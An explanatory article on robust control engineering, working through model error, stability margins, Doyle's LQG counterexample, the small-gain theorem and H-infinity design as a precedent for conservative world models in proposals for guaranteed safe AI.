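# Robust control and unmodeled dynamics as a precedent for conservative models

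## Feedback, models and model error

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with differences between a machine and the mathematics used to describe it. A control system, such as an autopilot or a thermostat, measures what a machine does and keeps adjusting the machine's inputs. Engineers choose the rule for these adjustments using a simplified description, the nominal model, and then apply the rule to the real system, called the plant. (In calculations, "plant" also means a more detailed mathematical stand-in for the real system.) The nominal model never matches the plant exactly, so a proof that the rule works on the model doesn't guarantee that it works on the machine. Robust control narrows this gap by proving that the rule works for every system within a stated distance of the nominal model.

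Engineers used safety factors to guard against model error long before they had a general theory of it. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, date the theory to the early 1980s, when researchers found a mathematical notion of uncertainty they could calculate with, which reconnected the field with Hendrik Bode's older work. More recent proposals in AI safety for "guaranteed safe AI" follow a similar pattern. They involve proving an AI system safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and making that model conservative enough to allow for its errors. Control engineers have some forty years of experience with proofs of this kind, including cases in which the assumed limit on the error was false.

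### The loop

Feedback means the controller computes its next action from the measured results of its earlier ones. A sensor measures the plant's output y, the controller subtracts it from the desired value r, and the difference determines the plant's input u. The simplest rule is proportional feedback, u = k(r − y), where the positive number k is the controller's gain.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005) point out in *Multivariable Feedback Control* that if the model were exact and the designer knew every disturbance, a controller could in principle compute the perfect input from the model alone, without feedback. Engineers use feedback because disturbances are unknown, models are inexact, and nothing else can stabilize an unstable plant. For his 1927 telephone amplifier, Harold Black took an amplifier with far more gain than he needed and fed part of its output back, so that a simple feedback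 network set the overall amplification and drift in the amplifier hardly mattered. But feedback can also make a stable system unstable, which Åström (2020) lists first among its bad properties in *Feedback Fundamentals*.

Take a nominal model in which the output obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u. Engineers write this as the transfer function 2/(s+1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. With no input the output decays to zero, and with a constant input of 1 it settles at 2. Substituting the proportional rule gives

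dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y + 2kr.

A linear system is stable if any deviation from its resting state dies out. Here deviations shrink as e^(−(1+2k)t), so the loop is stable for every positive k. Raising k also makes the loop faster and more accurate, so the nominal model gives no reason to limit k. The output settles at 2k/(1+2k) of the desired value, which is 10/11 at k = 5 and 40/41 at k = 20.

### Gain, phase and the sensitivity functions

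When a sine wave is fed into a stable linear system, the output, once start-up effects fade, is a sine wave of the same frequency with a different height and a shift in time. The ratio of output height to input height is the system's gain at that frequency. The shift, expressed as an angle with 360° to the full cycle, is the phase. Gain and phase at all frequencies make up the frequency response. Substituting s = jω into the transfer function, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second (about 6.3 rad/s make one cycle per second), gives a complex number whose size is the gain and whose angle is the phase. For 2/(s+1), the gain is 2 at very low frequencies and about 0.2 at 10 rad/s. The output lags the input by 45° at 1 rad/s and by 84° at 10 rad/s, and the lag never reaches 90°.

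Lag matters because the controller subtracts the measured output. At a frequency where the wave comes back half a cycle late, subtracting it has the same effect as adding an undelayed wave, so the correction reinforces the error. If the gain once around the loop is 1 or more at that frequency, the oscillation sustains itself or grows. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the exact condition, due to Bode, for loops whose components are stable and whose lag passes 180° only once. Such a loop is stable if and only if its gain is below 1 at the frequency where the lag is 180°. The nominal model's lag never reaches 180°, so no positive k makes the loop unstable.

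The effect of the loop on outside signals comes out of one line of algebra. Let L be the product of the controller's transfer function and the plant's, d a disturbance added to the output, and n the sensor's noise. Then y = L(r − y − n) + d, and solving for y gives

y = T r + S d − T n, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

S is the sensitivity function and T the complementary sensitivity function. Their sum is (1 + L)/(1 + L), so S + T = 1 at every frequency, for every plant and controller. S is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback. Bode named it for a second property: a small percentage change in the plant changes T by S times that percentage. With the plant 2/(s+1) and gain k = 5, S is 1/11 for constant signals, so if the coefficient 2 is wrong by 10%, the settled output changes by about 1%.

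Because of the identity, S and T cannot both be small at the same frequency. In lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm, Johansson links disturbance suppression to S, and robustness against noise and unmodeled dynamics (behaviour of the real system that the nominal model leaves out) to T. Designers therefore usually keep S small at low frequencies, where disturbances are slow and the model is accurate, and let T fall off at high frequencies, where the model is inaccurate.

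### The example plant

Suppose now that the plant is the nominal model multiplied by one more factor:

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The factor equals 1 at zero frequency, so the plant and model settle at the same value under a constant input. For slow signals it acts like a delay of about 0.13 seconds, which is easy to miss in a response that takes several seconds. The relative difference between plant and model is 13% at 1 rad/s, reaches 100% at 10.7 rad/s and stays above 100% at higher frequencies.

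Under proportional feedback, stability depends on the roots of 1 + L = 0, which engineers call the closed-loop poles: the loop is stable exactly when every root has a negative real part. For this plant the equation is

(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458k = s³ + 31s² + 259s + (229 + 458k) = 0.

The Routh test gives the stability limit without solving the cubic. All roots of s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ have negative real parts if and only if the three coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ is greater than a₀. Here that means 31 × 259 = 8029 > 229 + 458k, or k < 7800/458, which is about 17.0. At the limit the cubic factors into (s + 31)(s² + 259), and the second factor describes an oscillation at √259, or about 16.1 rad/s, that neither grows nor decays. The frequency response gives the same limit. At 16.1 rad/s the nominal part lags by 86.4° and the extra factor by 93.6°, for a total of 180°, and the plant's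 gain is 0.0587, or 1/17.0.

At k = 20 the nominal model predicts that the loop corrects errors within about a tenth of a second. But the plant's loop has roots at about −32.1 and 0.53 ± 17.1j, so it oscillates with an amplitude that doubles every 1.3 seconds. S and T show the problem at lower gains, before the loop becomes unstable. At 16.1 rad/s L is a negative real number, −k/17.0. With k = 5, S is 1.42 and T is −0.42, so the feedback amplifies disturbances at that frequency by 42%. With k = 15 the loop is still stable, but S is 8.4 and T is −7.4.

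This plant comes from *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, a 1983 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues. They describe the plant as nominally first order with a pair of unmodeled poles, and they use it to test adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation. Their simulations start at a feedback gain of k = 0.65, and their closed-loop cubic, s³ + 31s² + 259s + 527, is the one above with that value of k. They give 16.1 rad/s as the frequency of 180° lag. They do not state the limit of 17.0 on k, which follows from the Routh test.

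### Four ways for a model to be wrong

The factor that Rohrs and colleagues added is an example of unmodeled dynamics. A model can also have wrong coefficients or treat a nonlinear system as linear. Even when the model is right, an outside disturbance can act on the system.

Wrong coefficients, or parametric uncertainty, arise because measurements have tolerances, parts age, and units from the same production line differ. They do not destabilize the nominal loop. If 2/(s+1) is replaced by b/(s+a) with any positive a and b, the closed-loop pole moves to −(a + bk), which is negative for every positive k, even if the coefficients are off by a factor of a thousand.

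Unmodeled dynamics change the form of the equation, so no choice of a and b reproduces them. They arise because motors take time to respond, structures bend and signals arrive late. Engineers don't know some of these dynamics and leave out others by choice. The course notes *Uncertainty (in) modelling* observe that a complex model tends to produce a complex controller, which industry does not appreciate, so engineers omit dynamics they could have described. Skogestad and Postlethwaite hold that the uncertainty always exceeds 100% at some frequency. Rohrs and colleagues argue that models always leave something out at high frequencies, and that "it is futile to try to model unmodeled dynamics".

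Nonlinearity means that doubling the input does not double the output. A valve cannot open further once it is fully open, and an aircraft's response to its rudder changes with speed. A linear model can be accurate near one operating condition and badly wrong away from it. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, complain that the range of inputs for which a model holds usually goes unstated, since systems theory has no "truth in modeling" law. Skogestad and Postlethwaite count nonlinearity among the reasons why coefficients vary, while Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, lists unmodeled nonlinearities as a separate source of model error. Treating them separately seems preferable here, because a coefficient that changes with the size of the signal can produce behaviour that no fixed coefficient produces.

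An outside disturbance is an unknown input, such as a gust of wind or a load on a motor. In a linear loop with a fixed controller, it can degrade performance but cannot cause instability, because the closed-loop poles do not depend on it. Model error can cause instability because it acts through the feedback. Let the true plant be P + E, where P is the nominal model and E is the error. The output is then Pu + Eu + d, where u is the control input and d is the disturbance. Since u depends on the output, Eu does too, so the error creates an additional feedback loop. Skogestad and Postlethwaite use this argument against representing model error as extra random noise. However large the designer makes the noise, it never destabilizes the calculated loop, but the real error may well destabilize the real one.

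### Margins and the form of a guarantee

The oldest protection is a stability margin, the amount by which a loop's gain or phase can change before the loop becomes unstable. At k = 5 the example plant's gain margin is 17.0/5, or about 3.4 (10.6 decibels). The phase margin is the extra lag the loop tolerates at the frequency where its gain is 1. Here that frequency is 7.9 rad/s and the phase margin is about 43°, so a further delay of just under 0.1 seconds would reduce the margin to zero. Computed on the nominal model, the same controller has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 96°.

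American military specifications for flight control required margins. Lehtomaki and colleagues quote the reasons: errors in the mathematical model and its data, variation through weather, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and wear, and maintenance mistakes. For aircraft with several loops, the specification required testing one loop at a time, with the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that real errors are not confined to one loop, since a change of speed or altitude alters the effect of all the control surfaces. Doyle and colleagues warn that even in a single loop, the gain and phase margins may both be comfortable while a small simultaneous change in gain and phase causes instability. The loop fails when L equals −1 at some frequency, and the two margins measure the distance to −1 in only two directions. The shortest distance in any direction is 1 divided by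 the peak size of S. For the example at k = 5, that peak is about 1.97, so L never comes closer to −1 than about 0.51.

A gain margin is already a robust guarantee in miniature. It covers a whole family of plants, here every plant obtained by multiplying the example by a constant between 0 and 3.4, and the claim is that k = 5 stabilizes all of them. Doyle and colleagues give the general form. It needs a controller C, a set of plants and a property, and the theorem reads:

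for every plant P in the set, the loop formed by C and P has the property.

Robust control uses one fixed controller for every plant in an uncertainty set, which by convention separates it from adaptive control. The error bound, the assumed limit on the difference between the nominal model and the real plant, determines the size of the set. Engineers speak of robust stability when the controller keeps every plant in the set stable, and of robust performance when it achieves a stated level of performance for all of them.

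Applying the theorem to a real machine requires assuming that the machine behaves like some member of the set. The proof of the theorem does not support this assumption. Experiments can refute it by producing a response that no member of the set could give, but they cannot establish it, because there are always more experiments that could be run. Doyle and colleagues ask that the set at least reproduce every response observed so far. They write that covering everything the real system might do is impossible, and that a "leap of faith" on the engineer's part always remains.

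The example shows that a guarantee can hold for a very large set of models and still not cover the real plant. Proportional feedback with any positive k stabilizes b/(s+a) for all positive a and b. This theorem covers infinitely many systems, some of them very different from the nominal model, but not the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, which goes unstable at k = 20.

A set can also be too large. Engineers often replace an awkward set with a bigger one that is easier to calculate with, and the controller must then cope with systems that never occur. Control engineers call the resulting loss of performance, or rejection of safe designs, conservatism. Suppose the designer of the example loop allows for a plant gain of up to 20 times its stated value. Then k must stay below 0.85, and the loop lets through at least 37% of a constant disturbance, compared with 9% at k = 5. If the gain never exceeds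 3 times its stated value, k = 5 would have been safe.

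## Why optimal controllers can fail on slightly different systems

Around 1960 control theorists began to compute controllers by optimization instead of adjusting gains by hand. *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979), the final report of a Honeywell project for the US Office of Naval Research, lists the method's expected benefits: optimal performance, guaranteed stability, designs that coordinate several inputs, and automatic computation. It adds that, with few exceptions, these benefits had not been achieved in practice. Much of the problem came from optimizing for a single model.

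### Linear-quadratic control

Linear-quadratic (LQ) control describes a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities that determines its future behaviour. The nominal model is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B hold the coefficients and u is the input. The designer chooses weights Q and R and minimizes the cost

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

which penalizes both deviations from zero and control effort. The minimizing controller is a fixed gain, u = −Kx, and a computer finds K by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation.

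LQ control has large stability margins. With one input, the loop transfer function is L(s) = K(sI − A)⁻¹B, and Rudolf Kalman proved that the optimal K makes |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the robustness of LQ control to this inequality, which keeps L outside a circle of radius 1 around the critical point −1. Multiplying L by a constant m has the same effect on stability as moving the critical point to −1/m, which stays inside the circle for every m above 1/2. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain falls by less than half or grows by any amount. The points at distance 1 from both 0 and −1 lie 60° from the negative real axis, so the loop also tolerates up to 60° of phase change. In 1977 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended these margins to systems with several loops.

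The margins still don't cover everything a model leaves out. For the nominal model 2/(s+1), the weights Q = 420 and R = 1 give the gain k = 20. This gain destabilizes the plant of Rohrs and colleagues because the neglected factor adds more lag than the margin allows. Harvey and colleagues also note that the gain of an LQ loop falls only in proportion to 1/ω at high frequencies, which is too slow for many design specifications.

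### Adding the Kalman filter

LQ control requires a measurement of every state, and most machines have fewer sensors than that. The Kalman filter estimates the states from the available measurements, y = Cx + v, where v is sensor noise. It runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects the copy whenever the measured output differs from the predicted one:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + G(y − Cx̂).

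Here x̂ is the estimate and G is the filter gain. If the sensor noise and the random disturbances on the state are Gaussian white noise of known intensity, a second Riccati equation gives the G that minimizes the estimate's mean squared error.

Engineers call the combination u = −Kx̂ linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Under the separation principle, the designer can compute K as if the state were measured exactly and compute G without regard to the control cost, and the pair still minimizes the average cost. This result requires exact values of A, B, C and the noise intensities.

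### Doyle's counterexample

Whether LQG control kept any of the LQ margins remained open until Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in a three-word abstract: "There are none." His example has two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

In matrix form, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0], with semicolons separating rows. The disturbance w has intensity σ and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two Riccati equations gives

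u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q),
G = [d; d], with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Doyle then multiplies the plant's input by a constant m and leaves the controller unchanged. The nominal value is m = 1. Two states and two estimates make four closed-loop poles, the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. Only its last two coefficients depend on m:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

Stability requires both to be positive, and the second is positive only if m < 1 + 1/(df).

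With q = σ = 1, f and d are both 4.24 and the upper limit on the gain is 1.056, so a 6% increase in the plant's gain destabilizes the loop. The Routh test gives a lower limit of about 0.92. The phase margin is 9°. If both states were measured, a controller designed with the same weights would keep the loop stable even if the gain fell by more than half or grew without limit.

Raising q or σ reduces the gain error the loop can tolerate. Doyle notes that control engineers had often regarded the corresponding choices, a small control penalty and a large assumed disturbance, as informal ways to improve a design. When q and σ are both near 100 million, f and d are about 10,000, and a gain increase of one part in 100 million is enough to destabilize the loop. Lowering q and σ hardly helps, because f and d never fall below 4, so the gain limit never exceeds 1 + 1/16.

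### Why the estimator removes the margins

The filter contains a copy of the model, including the nominal effect of the input. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Leaving out the noise terms, it obeys

de/dt = (A − GC)e + (m − 1)Bu.

When m = 1, the input drops out of the error equation because the plant and its copy respond to it identically. The closed-loop poles are then those of A − BK and A − GC, so K and G can be designed separately. For any other m, the input drives the estimation error, and the error drives the input because u = −K(x − e). The wrong gain therefore creates a feedback loop that neither optimization included.

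In Doyle's example, the gain around this extra loop is (m − 1)df for constant signals. Instability begins when this gain reaches 1, which gives the same limit on m as before. The nominal loop transfer function L also has a small margin. At zero frequency it equals −df/(1 + df), which for q = σ = 1 is −0.947, only 0.053 from the critical point, whereas Kalman's inequality would have kept L at least 1 away.

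### Loop transfer recovery

Doyle suggested making the filter less than optimal by designing it for fictitious noise. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned this into a procedure now known as loop transfer recovery. The designer replaces the true disturbance intensity Q₀ in the filter's Riccati equation with

Q₀ + g²BVBᵀ,

where V is any positive definite matrix and g is a number the designer increases. The extra term represents noise that enters through the control input. As g grows, the loop transfer function at the plant's input approaches that of LQ control with all states measured, and the margins return. Full recovery generally requires a plant with as many outputs as inputs and no zeros in the right half of the complex plane. Such zeros occur, for example, in systems whose output first moves the wrong way after a step in the input.

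The effect of added noise on the margin depends on its direction. In Doyle's example, w pushes both states equally, so raising σ reduces the margin. The input pushes only x₂, and with q = σ = 1, adding fictitious noise of intensity one million to that state alone lets the loop tolerate a sixfold increase in gain and about 51° of extra lag. However, the mean squared error of the estimate of x₁ under the true noise rises from 4.2 to about 36. Harvey and colleagues describe the choice of g as a trade-off between stability margins and the accuracy of the estimate.

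### Controllers sensitive to their own coefficients

The errors discussed so far concern the plant, but Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya examined errors in the controller in their 1997 paper "Robust, Fragile, or Optimal?" They took optimal and robust controllers from the literature and argued that tiny changes in the controllers' coefficients, such as rounding might cause, could destabilize the loop. A controller designed to tolerate a whole set of plants might therefore fail because a computer stored its coefficients imprecisely.

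Doyle's example shows how this can happen. As a single transfer function from y to −u, its controller is

df(2s − 1) / (s² + (d + f − 2)s + 1 + df).

The constant term of the closed-loop polynomial is (1 + df) − df = 1. With f = d = 10,000, this is the difference between 100,000,001 and 100,000,000. A computer that keeps seven or eight significant digits rounds both to the same number, so the constant term becomes zero and the loop is no longer stable. If the controller instead runs the filter equation and multiplies the estimates by f, rounding f and d does not destabilize the loop, because the closed-loop polynomial then factors into (s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1), which is stable for all f and d above 2.

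In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Pertti Mäkilä raised the question of implementation, and Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected his objections. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio argue that the stability margin Keel and Bhattacharyya used can be very conservative, so it may label a controller fragile when it isn't. Others found non-fragile controllers with near-optimal cost in the same kind of problem. On this evidence, fragility is a hazard of some designs and some ways of coding them, but it doesn't follow from optimization itself.

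### Accuracy against robustness in learned control

In perception-based control, a camera and a learned map from images to position replace an ordinary sensor. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, treat the map's errors as sensor noise, with a covariance R estimated from training data, and study the effect of errors in that estimate. For linear filters with a constant gain, they measure accuracy by the mean squared error and sensitivity by how fast that error grows with R. They prove that the lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the designer accepts more error. The Kalman filter is at one end of this trade-off, where accuracy and sensitivity are both highest. When the system is stable by itself, the filter at the other end ignores the sensor.

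Their formula for the best compromise amounts to a Kalman filter designed for noisier measurements, with covariance R + γI instead of R, where γ bounds the total change in the noise. In a simulation of a vehicle following a path, a controller with the ordinary Kalman filter did better than one with this filter at the nominal noise level, but worse when the noise variance was 25 times higher. They also compared six filters on perception errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather. The most accurate filter lost the largest share of its accuracy in the rain.

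"Robustness" has a narrower meaning here than in Doyle's example, because changed noise, like any outside disturbance, cannot destabilize a linear loop. The remedies also affect the filter in opposite ways. Loop transfer recovery adds fictitious noise at the plant's input, which makes the filter follow the sensor more closely, while Al Makdah and colleagues add it at the sensor, which makes the filter follow the sensor less. Protecting a design against a wrong plant gain can therefore make it more vulnerable to a noisy camera.

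Like model error, a perception error that varies with the state can destabilize the control loop. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) bases its guarantee on a limit on how strongly such errors affect the state. The general argument is conservative, but the paper shows that for one class of systems the limit is necessary as well as sufficient.

*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) connects Doyle's example to the amount of data needed to learn a controller. It uses a discrete-time version in which one number, r, sets both the control penalty and the sensor noise, and the strength of the input is unknown. As r goes to zero, the cost of the best controller approaches a constant, but the extra cost of a controller learned from N experiments grows at least in proportion to 1/(N r^(3/2)). A better sensor can therefore make learning harder.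 If r falls by a factor of 100, the lower bound on the data needed for the same extra cost rises by a factor of 1000. The bound holds once N is large enough, and it covers every algorithm that turns recorded data into a fixed linear controller.

They also find a variant that is fragile even though the plant is stable without control. Doyle had said such cases were easy to construct but had not published one. In discrete time, even measuring every state does not guarantee a fixed margin. In their example, a gain increase of less than 2√r is enough to destabilize the LQ loop.

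Lee and colleagues show that certainty equivalence, designing as if the estimated model were exact, does as well as any method in the limit of unlimited data. This holds only if the true system belongs to the family of models being fitted, a condition that unmodeled dynamics violate by definition. In one test, they give the learner an input coefficient with a small error ε, and it estimates another coefficient correctly in the long run. The excess cost is then proportional to ε²/r^(3/2), and further data do not reduce it. Adding fictitious noise makes the controller more robust in this case too, but raises the cost once data are plentiful.

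### From one model to a set of plants

Doyle said that LQG designers, like their predecessors, had to check the margins of each design. Harvey and colleagues went further, arguing that a nominal model is incomplete without an estimate of how large its error might be at each frequency. Their model of the CH-47, a helicopter with two rotors, assumed that a change in blade angle produced lift immediately. The rotor actually responds as an oscillator with a natural frequency of 25 rad/s and a damping ratio somewhere between 0.1 and 1. At the lowest damping, the relative error at 25 rad/s is about 510%. They took the largest error over the damping range at each frequency and designed controllers to keep the helicopter stable for every error below the resulting curve.

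The helicopter's slow motions are stable at some speeds and unstable at others, and the stability theorem did not allow for that kind of difference. Harvey and colleagues restricted each design to a single flight condition, so the guarantee did not cover changes of speed.

Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, writes that the distinction between robust and optimal control had effectively disappeared by then, although robust control is commonly seen as a reaction to the perceived shortcomings of optimal control. Control theorists still used optimization but changed the objective. H-infinity design, the best-known result, minimizes a loop's worst-case amplification, which determines how large a model error the loop can tolerate.

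## The small-gain theorem and H-infinity design

The small-gain theorem is the reason worst-case amplification determines how much model error a loop can tolerate. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, looked for conditions on the separate parts of a loop that would keep its signals bounded, without assuming at the outset that the parts were linear or constant over time. He proved that a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

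Gain here means the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs, where the size ‖e‖ of a signal is the square root of the integral of its square. Call the parts H₁ and H₂ and their gains g₁ and g₂, and let outside signals r₁ and r₂ enter the loop. The parts then receive the inputs e₁ = r₁ + H₂e₂ and e₂ = r₂ + H₁e₁, so

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + g₂‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + g₂‖r₂‖ + g₁g₂‖e₁‖.

If g₁g₂ is below 1, moving the last term to the left gives

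‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + g₂‖r₂‖) / (1 − g₁g₂).

Moving the term is valid only if ‖e₁‖ is finite, which the proof has to establish. The full argument therefore cuts off every signal at a time τ, so that its size is finite, and derives the same inequality. The right side stays below a fixed limit for every τ, so the complete signal is bounded too.

The theorem uses no information about phase, so it fails to guarantee stability for many loops that are stable. The nominal model 2/(s+1) has a gain of 2. Applied directly to this model and a proportional controller k, the theorem guarantees stability only for k < 0.5, although the loop is stable for every positive k. The theorem becomes useful when one of the two parts of the loop is the model error.

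### A test for relative error

Write the true plant as P(1 + Δ), where P is the nominal model and Δ is the relative error at each frequency. Kwakernaak (1982), in *A condition for robust stabilizability*, calls the factor 1 + Δ a multiplicative perturbation. The uncertainty set contains every plant whose Δ is stable and no larger than a chosen error bound W(ω) at each frequency ω. Engineers call this unstructured uncertainty, because W limits the size of the error and leaves its phase and its physical cause open. (The structured singular value, the subject of the next section, makes use of known causes.)

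With L and T computed from the nominal model, the characteristic equation of the true loop factors:

1 + L(1 + Δ) = (1 + L)(1 + TΔ).

The first factor belongs to the nominal loop, which is stable by design. The second belongs to a loop made of T and Δ, and the small-gain theorem applies to that one. For a linear system the gain is the H-infinity norm, the peak of the frequency response. The loop is therefore stable for every plant in the set if

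|T(jω)| W(ω) < 1 at every frequency.

Passing the test is also necessary for the controller to stabilize every plant in the set. Suppose |T|W is at least 1 at some frequency ω₀. Then the bound allows an error of size exactly 1/|T(jω₀)| at that frequency, and since it leaves the phase free, the error can have the phase that makes TΔ equal to −1. A factor such as (s − a)/(s + a), whose gain is 1 at every frequency, can supply this phase without changing the size. With that plant, the loop oscillates at ω₀ indefinitely. A failed test therefore proves that the controller fails to stabilize some plant in the set, though not necessarily the real one. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends this result to errors that are nonlinear or vary with time, using a modified definition of gain.

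Δ must be stable, because otherwise the inequality can hold while the loop is unstable. Take k = 0.2 and suppose the true plant is 2/(s − 1), which diverges without control. The relative error is then 2/(s − 1), and |TΔ| peaks at about 0.57, so the inequality holds at every frequency. But the closed-loop pole is at +0.6, so the loop is unstable. Lehtomaki and colleagues derive their robustness tests by continuously deforming the nominal frequency response into the true one, so they require both systems to have the same number of unstable poles.

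Their main test measures the error relative to the true plant instead of the nominal model, and compares it with |1 + L|. This test yields the margins of LQ control, which the |T| test cannot. On the example plant, though, the error measured this way is s(s + 30)/229, which grows without limit at high frequencies while |1 + L| falls to 1, so the test rejects every k, including the safe ones. How an engineer expresses the error can therefore determine whether a proof exists.

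### Three bounds for the example plant

For the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, the relative error is

Δ(s) = 229/(s² + 30s + 229) − 1 = −s(s + 30)/(s² + 30s + 229).

The relative error of the nominal model rises from zero at low frequencies to a peak of 1.157 at 21.3 rad/s, then settles towards 1. The nominal loop has T = 2k/(s + 1 + 2k), whose magnitude peaks at 2k/(1 + 2k) at zero frequency. The true stability limit on k, from the Routh test, is 17.03.

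| Error bound W | Gains the test certifies | Is the real plant in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact size of Δ at each frequency | k < 17.02 | Yes |
| 1.157 at every frequency | k < 3.18 | Yes |
| 0.10 at every frequency | every positive k | No |

The exact bound gives a limit on k only slightly below the true limit. At the true limit, TΔ equals −1 at 16.1 rad/s, so its size there is 1. Its size peaks at 15.9 rad/s and reaches 1 there at a slightly smaller k. The two limits are this close partly by luck, because the real error has nearly the worst possible phase near these frequencies.

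The constant bound uses the same peak value but ignores the frequency at which it occurs. The condition becomes 1.157 × 2k/(1 + 2k) < 1, or k < 1/(2 × 0.157). This rules out k = 5, which has a gain margin of 3.4 on the real plant. The bound excludes this gain because it allows a constant error of −1.157, which turns 2/(s+1) into −0.314/(s+1). That plant responds in the wrong direction, and proportional feedback destabilizes it once k exceeds 3.18. Watching the real plant settle would show that its response has the right sign, but a constant bound cannot express that information.

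At k = 20 the controller stabilizes every plant within 10% of the nominal model, but the real plant is outside that set and goes unstable. Any constant bound of 100% or less certifies every positive gain here, because T never reaches 1. An engineer could arrive at the 10% bound in good faith. The real error stays below 10% up to 0.77 rad/s, so tests using only waves with periods longer than about 8.2 seconds would support it. A later section covers how to obtain a bound from measurements.

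Some theorems replace the numerical bound with other assumptions. Kwakernaak proved that a single controller can stabilize a family of plants if their zeros stay in a bounded region of the left half-plane and, for a single loop, the high-frequency gain keeps its sign and stays within bounds. The plants themselves may be unstable. However, his proof relies on high controller gain, and his conditions exclude the kind of extra lag that Rohrs and colleagues added. Kwakernaak left that case open and called it practically important.

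### H-infinity synthesis

The |T|W test checks an existing controller, while H-infinity synthesis searches for one. Zames was also the first to formulate this problem. Early solutions needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) reduced the computation to two Riccati equations of the same kind as in LQG control.

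The designer begins by sorting the signals into four groups: the outside inputs w (disturbances, sensor noise, commands), the errors z to keep small, the measurements y and the control inputs u. Next come the weights. These are filters attached to w and z that express how large each disturbance may be and how much each error matters at each frequency. Putting W on the signal that T produces, for example, builds the robust stability test into the problem. The nominal model and the weights together form the generalized plant:

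dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, z = C₁x + D₁₂u, y = C₂x + D₂₁w.

The aim is a stabilizing controller that keeps the H-infinity norm from w to z below a number γ. If the designer has scaled the weights so that 1 is the limit for every requirement, a result with γ ≤ 1 meets all of them. After some normalizing assumptions, the designer picks a trial γ and looks for matrices X and Y that satisfy

AᵀX + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0,
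AY + YAᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y + B₁B₁ᵀ = 0.

A suitable controller exists if and only if both Riccati equations have stabilizing solutions, X and Y, with no negative eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ². Because of the last requirement, called the coupling condition, the control and estimation problems can each be solvable alone while the combined problem is not, which cannot happen in LQG control.

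If the conditions hold, formulas give a controller with as many states as the generalized plant. Like an LQG controller, it runs a copy of the model, but the copy also includes γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx̂, an estimate of the worst-case disturbance. The designer lowers γ and repeats the calculation until the conditions fail. As γ grows, the controller approaches the LQG one.

A version of the running example is small enough to work by hand. Let dx/dt = −x + 2(u + w₁) and y = x + w₂, and let z consist of x and u, all with weight 1. The two equations reduce to

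4(1 − 1/γ²)X² + 2X − 1 = 0, with Y = 4X.

At γ = 1.1, X is 0.434 and XY is 0.755, which is below γ² = 1.21, as the coupling condition requires. The formulas give the controller u = −4.02/(s + 5.92) · y. At γ = 0.9 both equations still have acceptable solutions, with X = 0.801, but XY is 2.57, which is above γ² = 0.81, so the coupling condition fails. The search converges on γ = 1, where the controller becomes proportional feedback with k = 1. Since T is among the transfer functions that γ limits, the design has a small-gain guarantee. For k = 1 the peak of T is 2/3, so the loop tolerates any stable relative error up to 150%, which covers the real plant. The loop also lets through a third of every constant disturbance, and the designer would have to change the weights to reduce that fraction.

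### Who chooses the weights

The theorem takes the weights as given. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel, who presented an H-infinity design procedure at the 1989 American Control Conference, called converting specifications into an H-infinity problem "the most interesting and difficult step". The project's control engineers carry out this step, and the quality of the guarantee depends on their evidence.

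*Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites* (Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers at Airbus Defence and Space chose the weights for a large telecommunications satellite. Thrusters disturb such a satellite whenever they correct its orbit, and its solar arrays vibrate with very little damping, at frequencies that shift as the arrays turn once a day. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) gives 0.1° as the limit on pointing error during orbit corrections. The engineers set the weight on S to 0.5, which keeps |S| below 2, because the design required 6 decibels of gain margin and 30° of phase margin. They set the disturbance weight to the allowed pointing error divided by the worst expected torque. Other weights limited the controller's response to sensor noise and kept the loop gain below one half at frequencies above a critical value,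 where the arrays flex.

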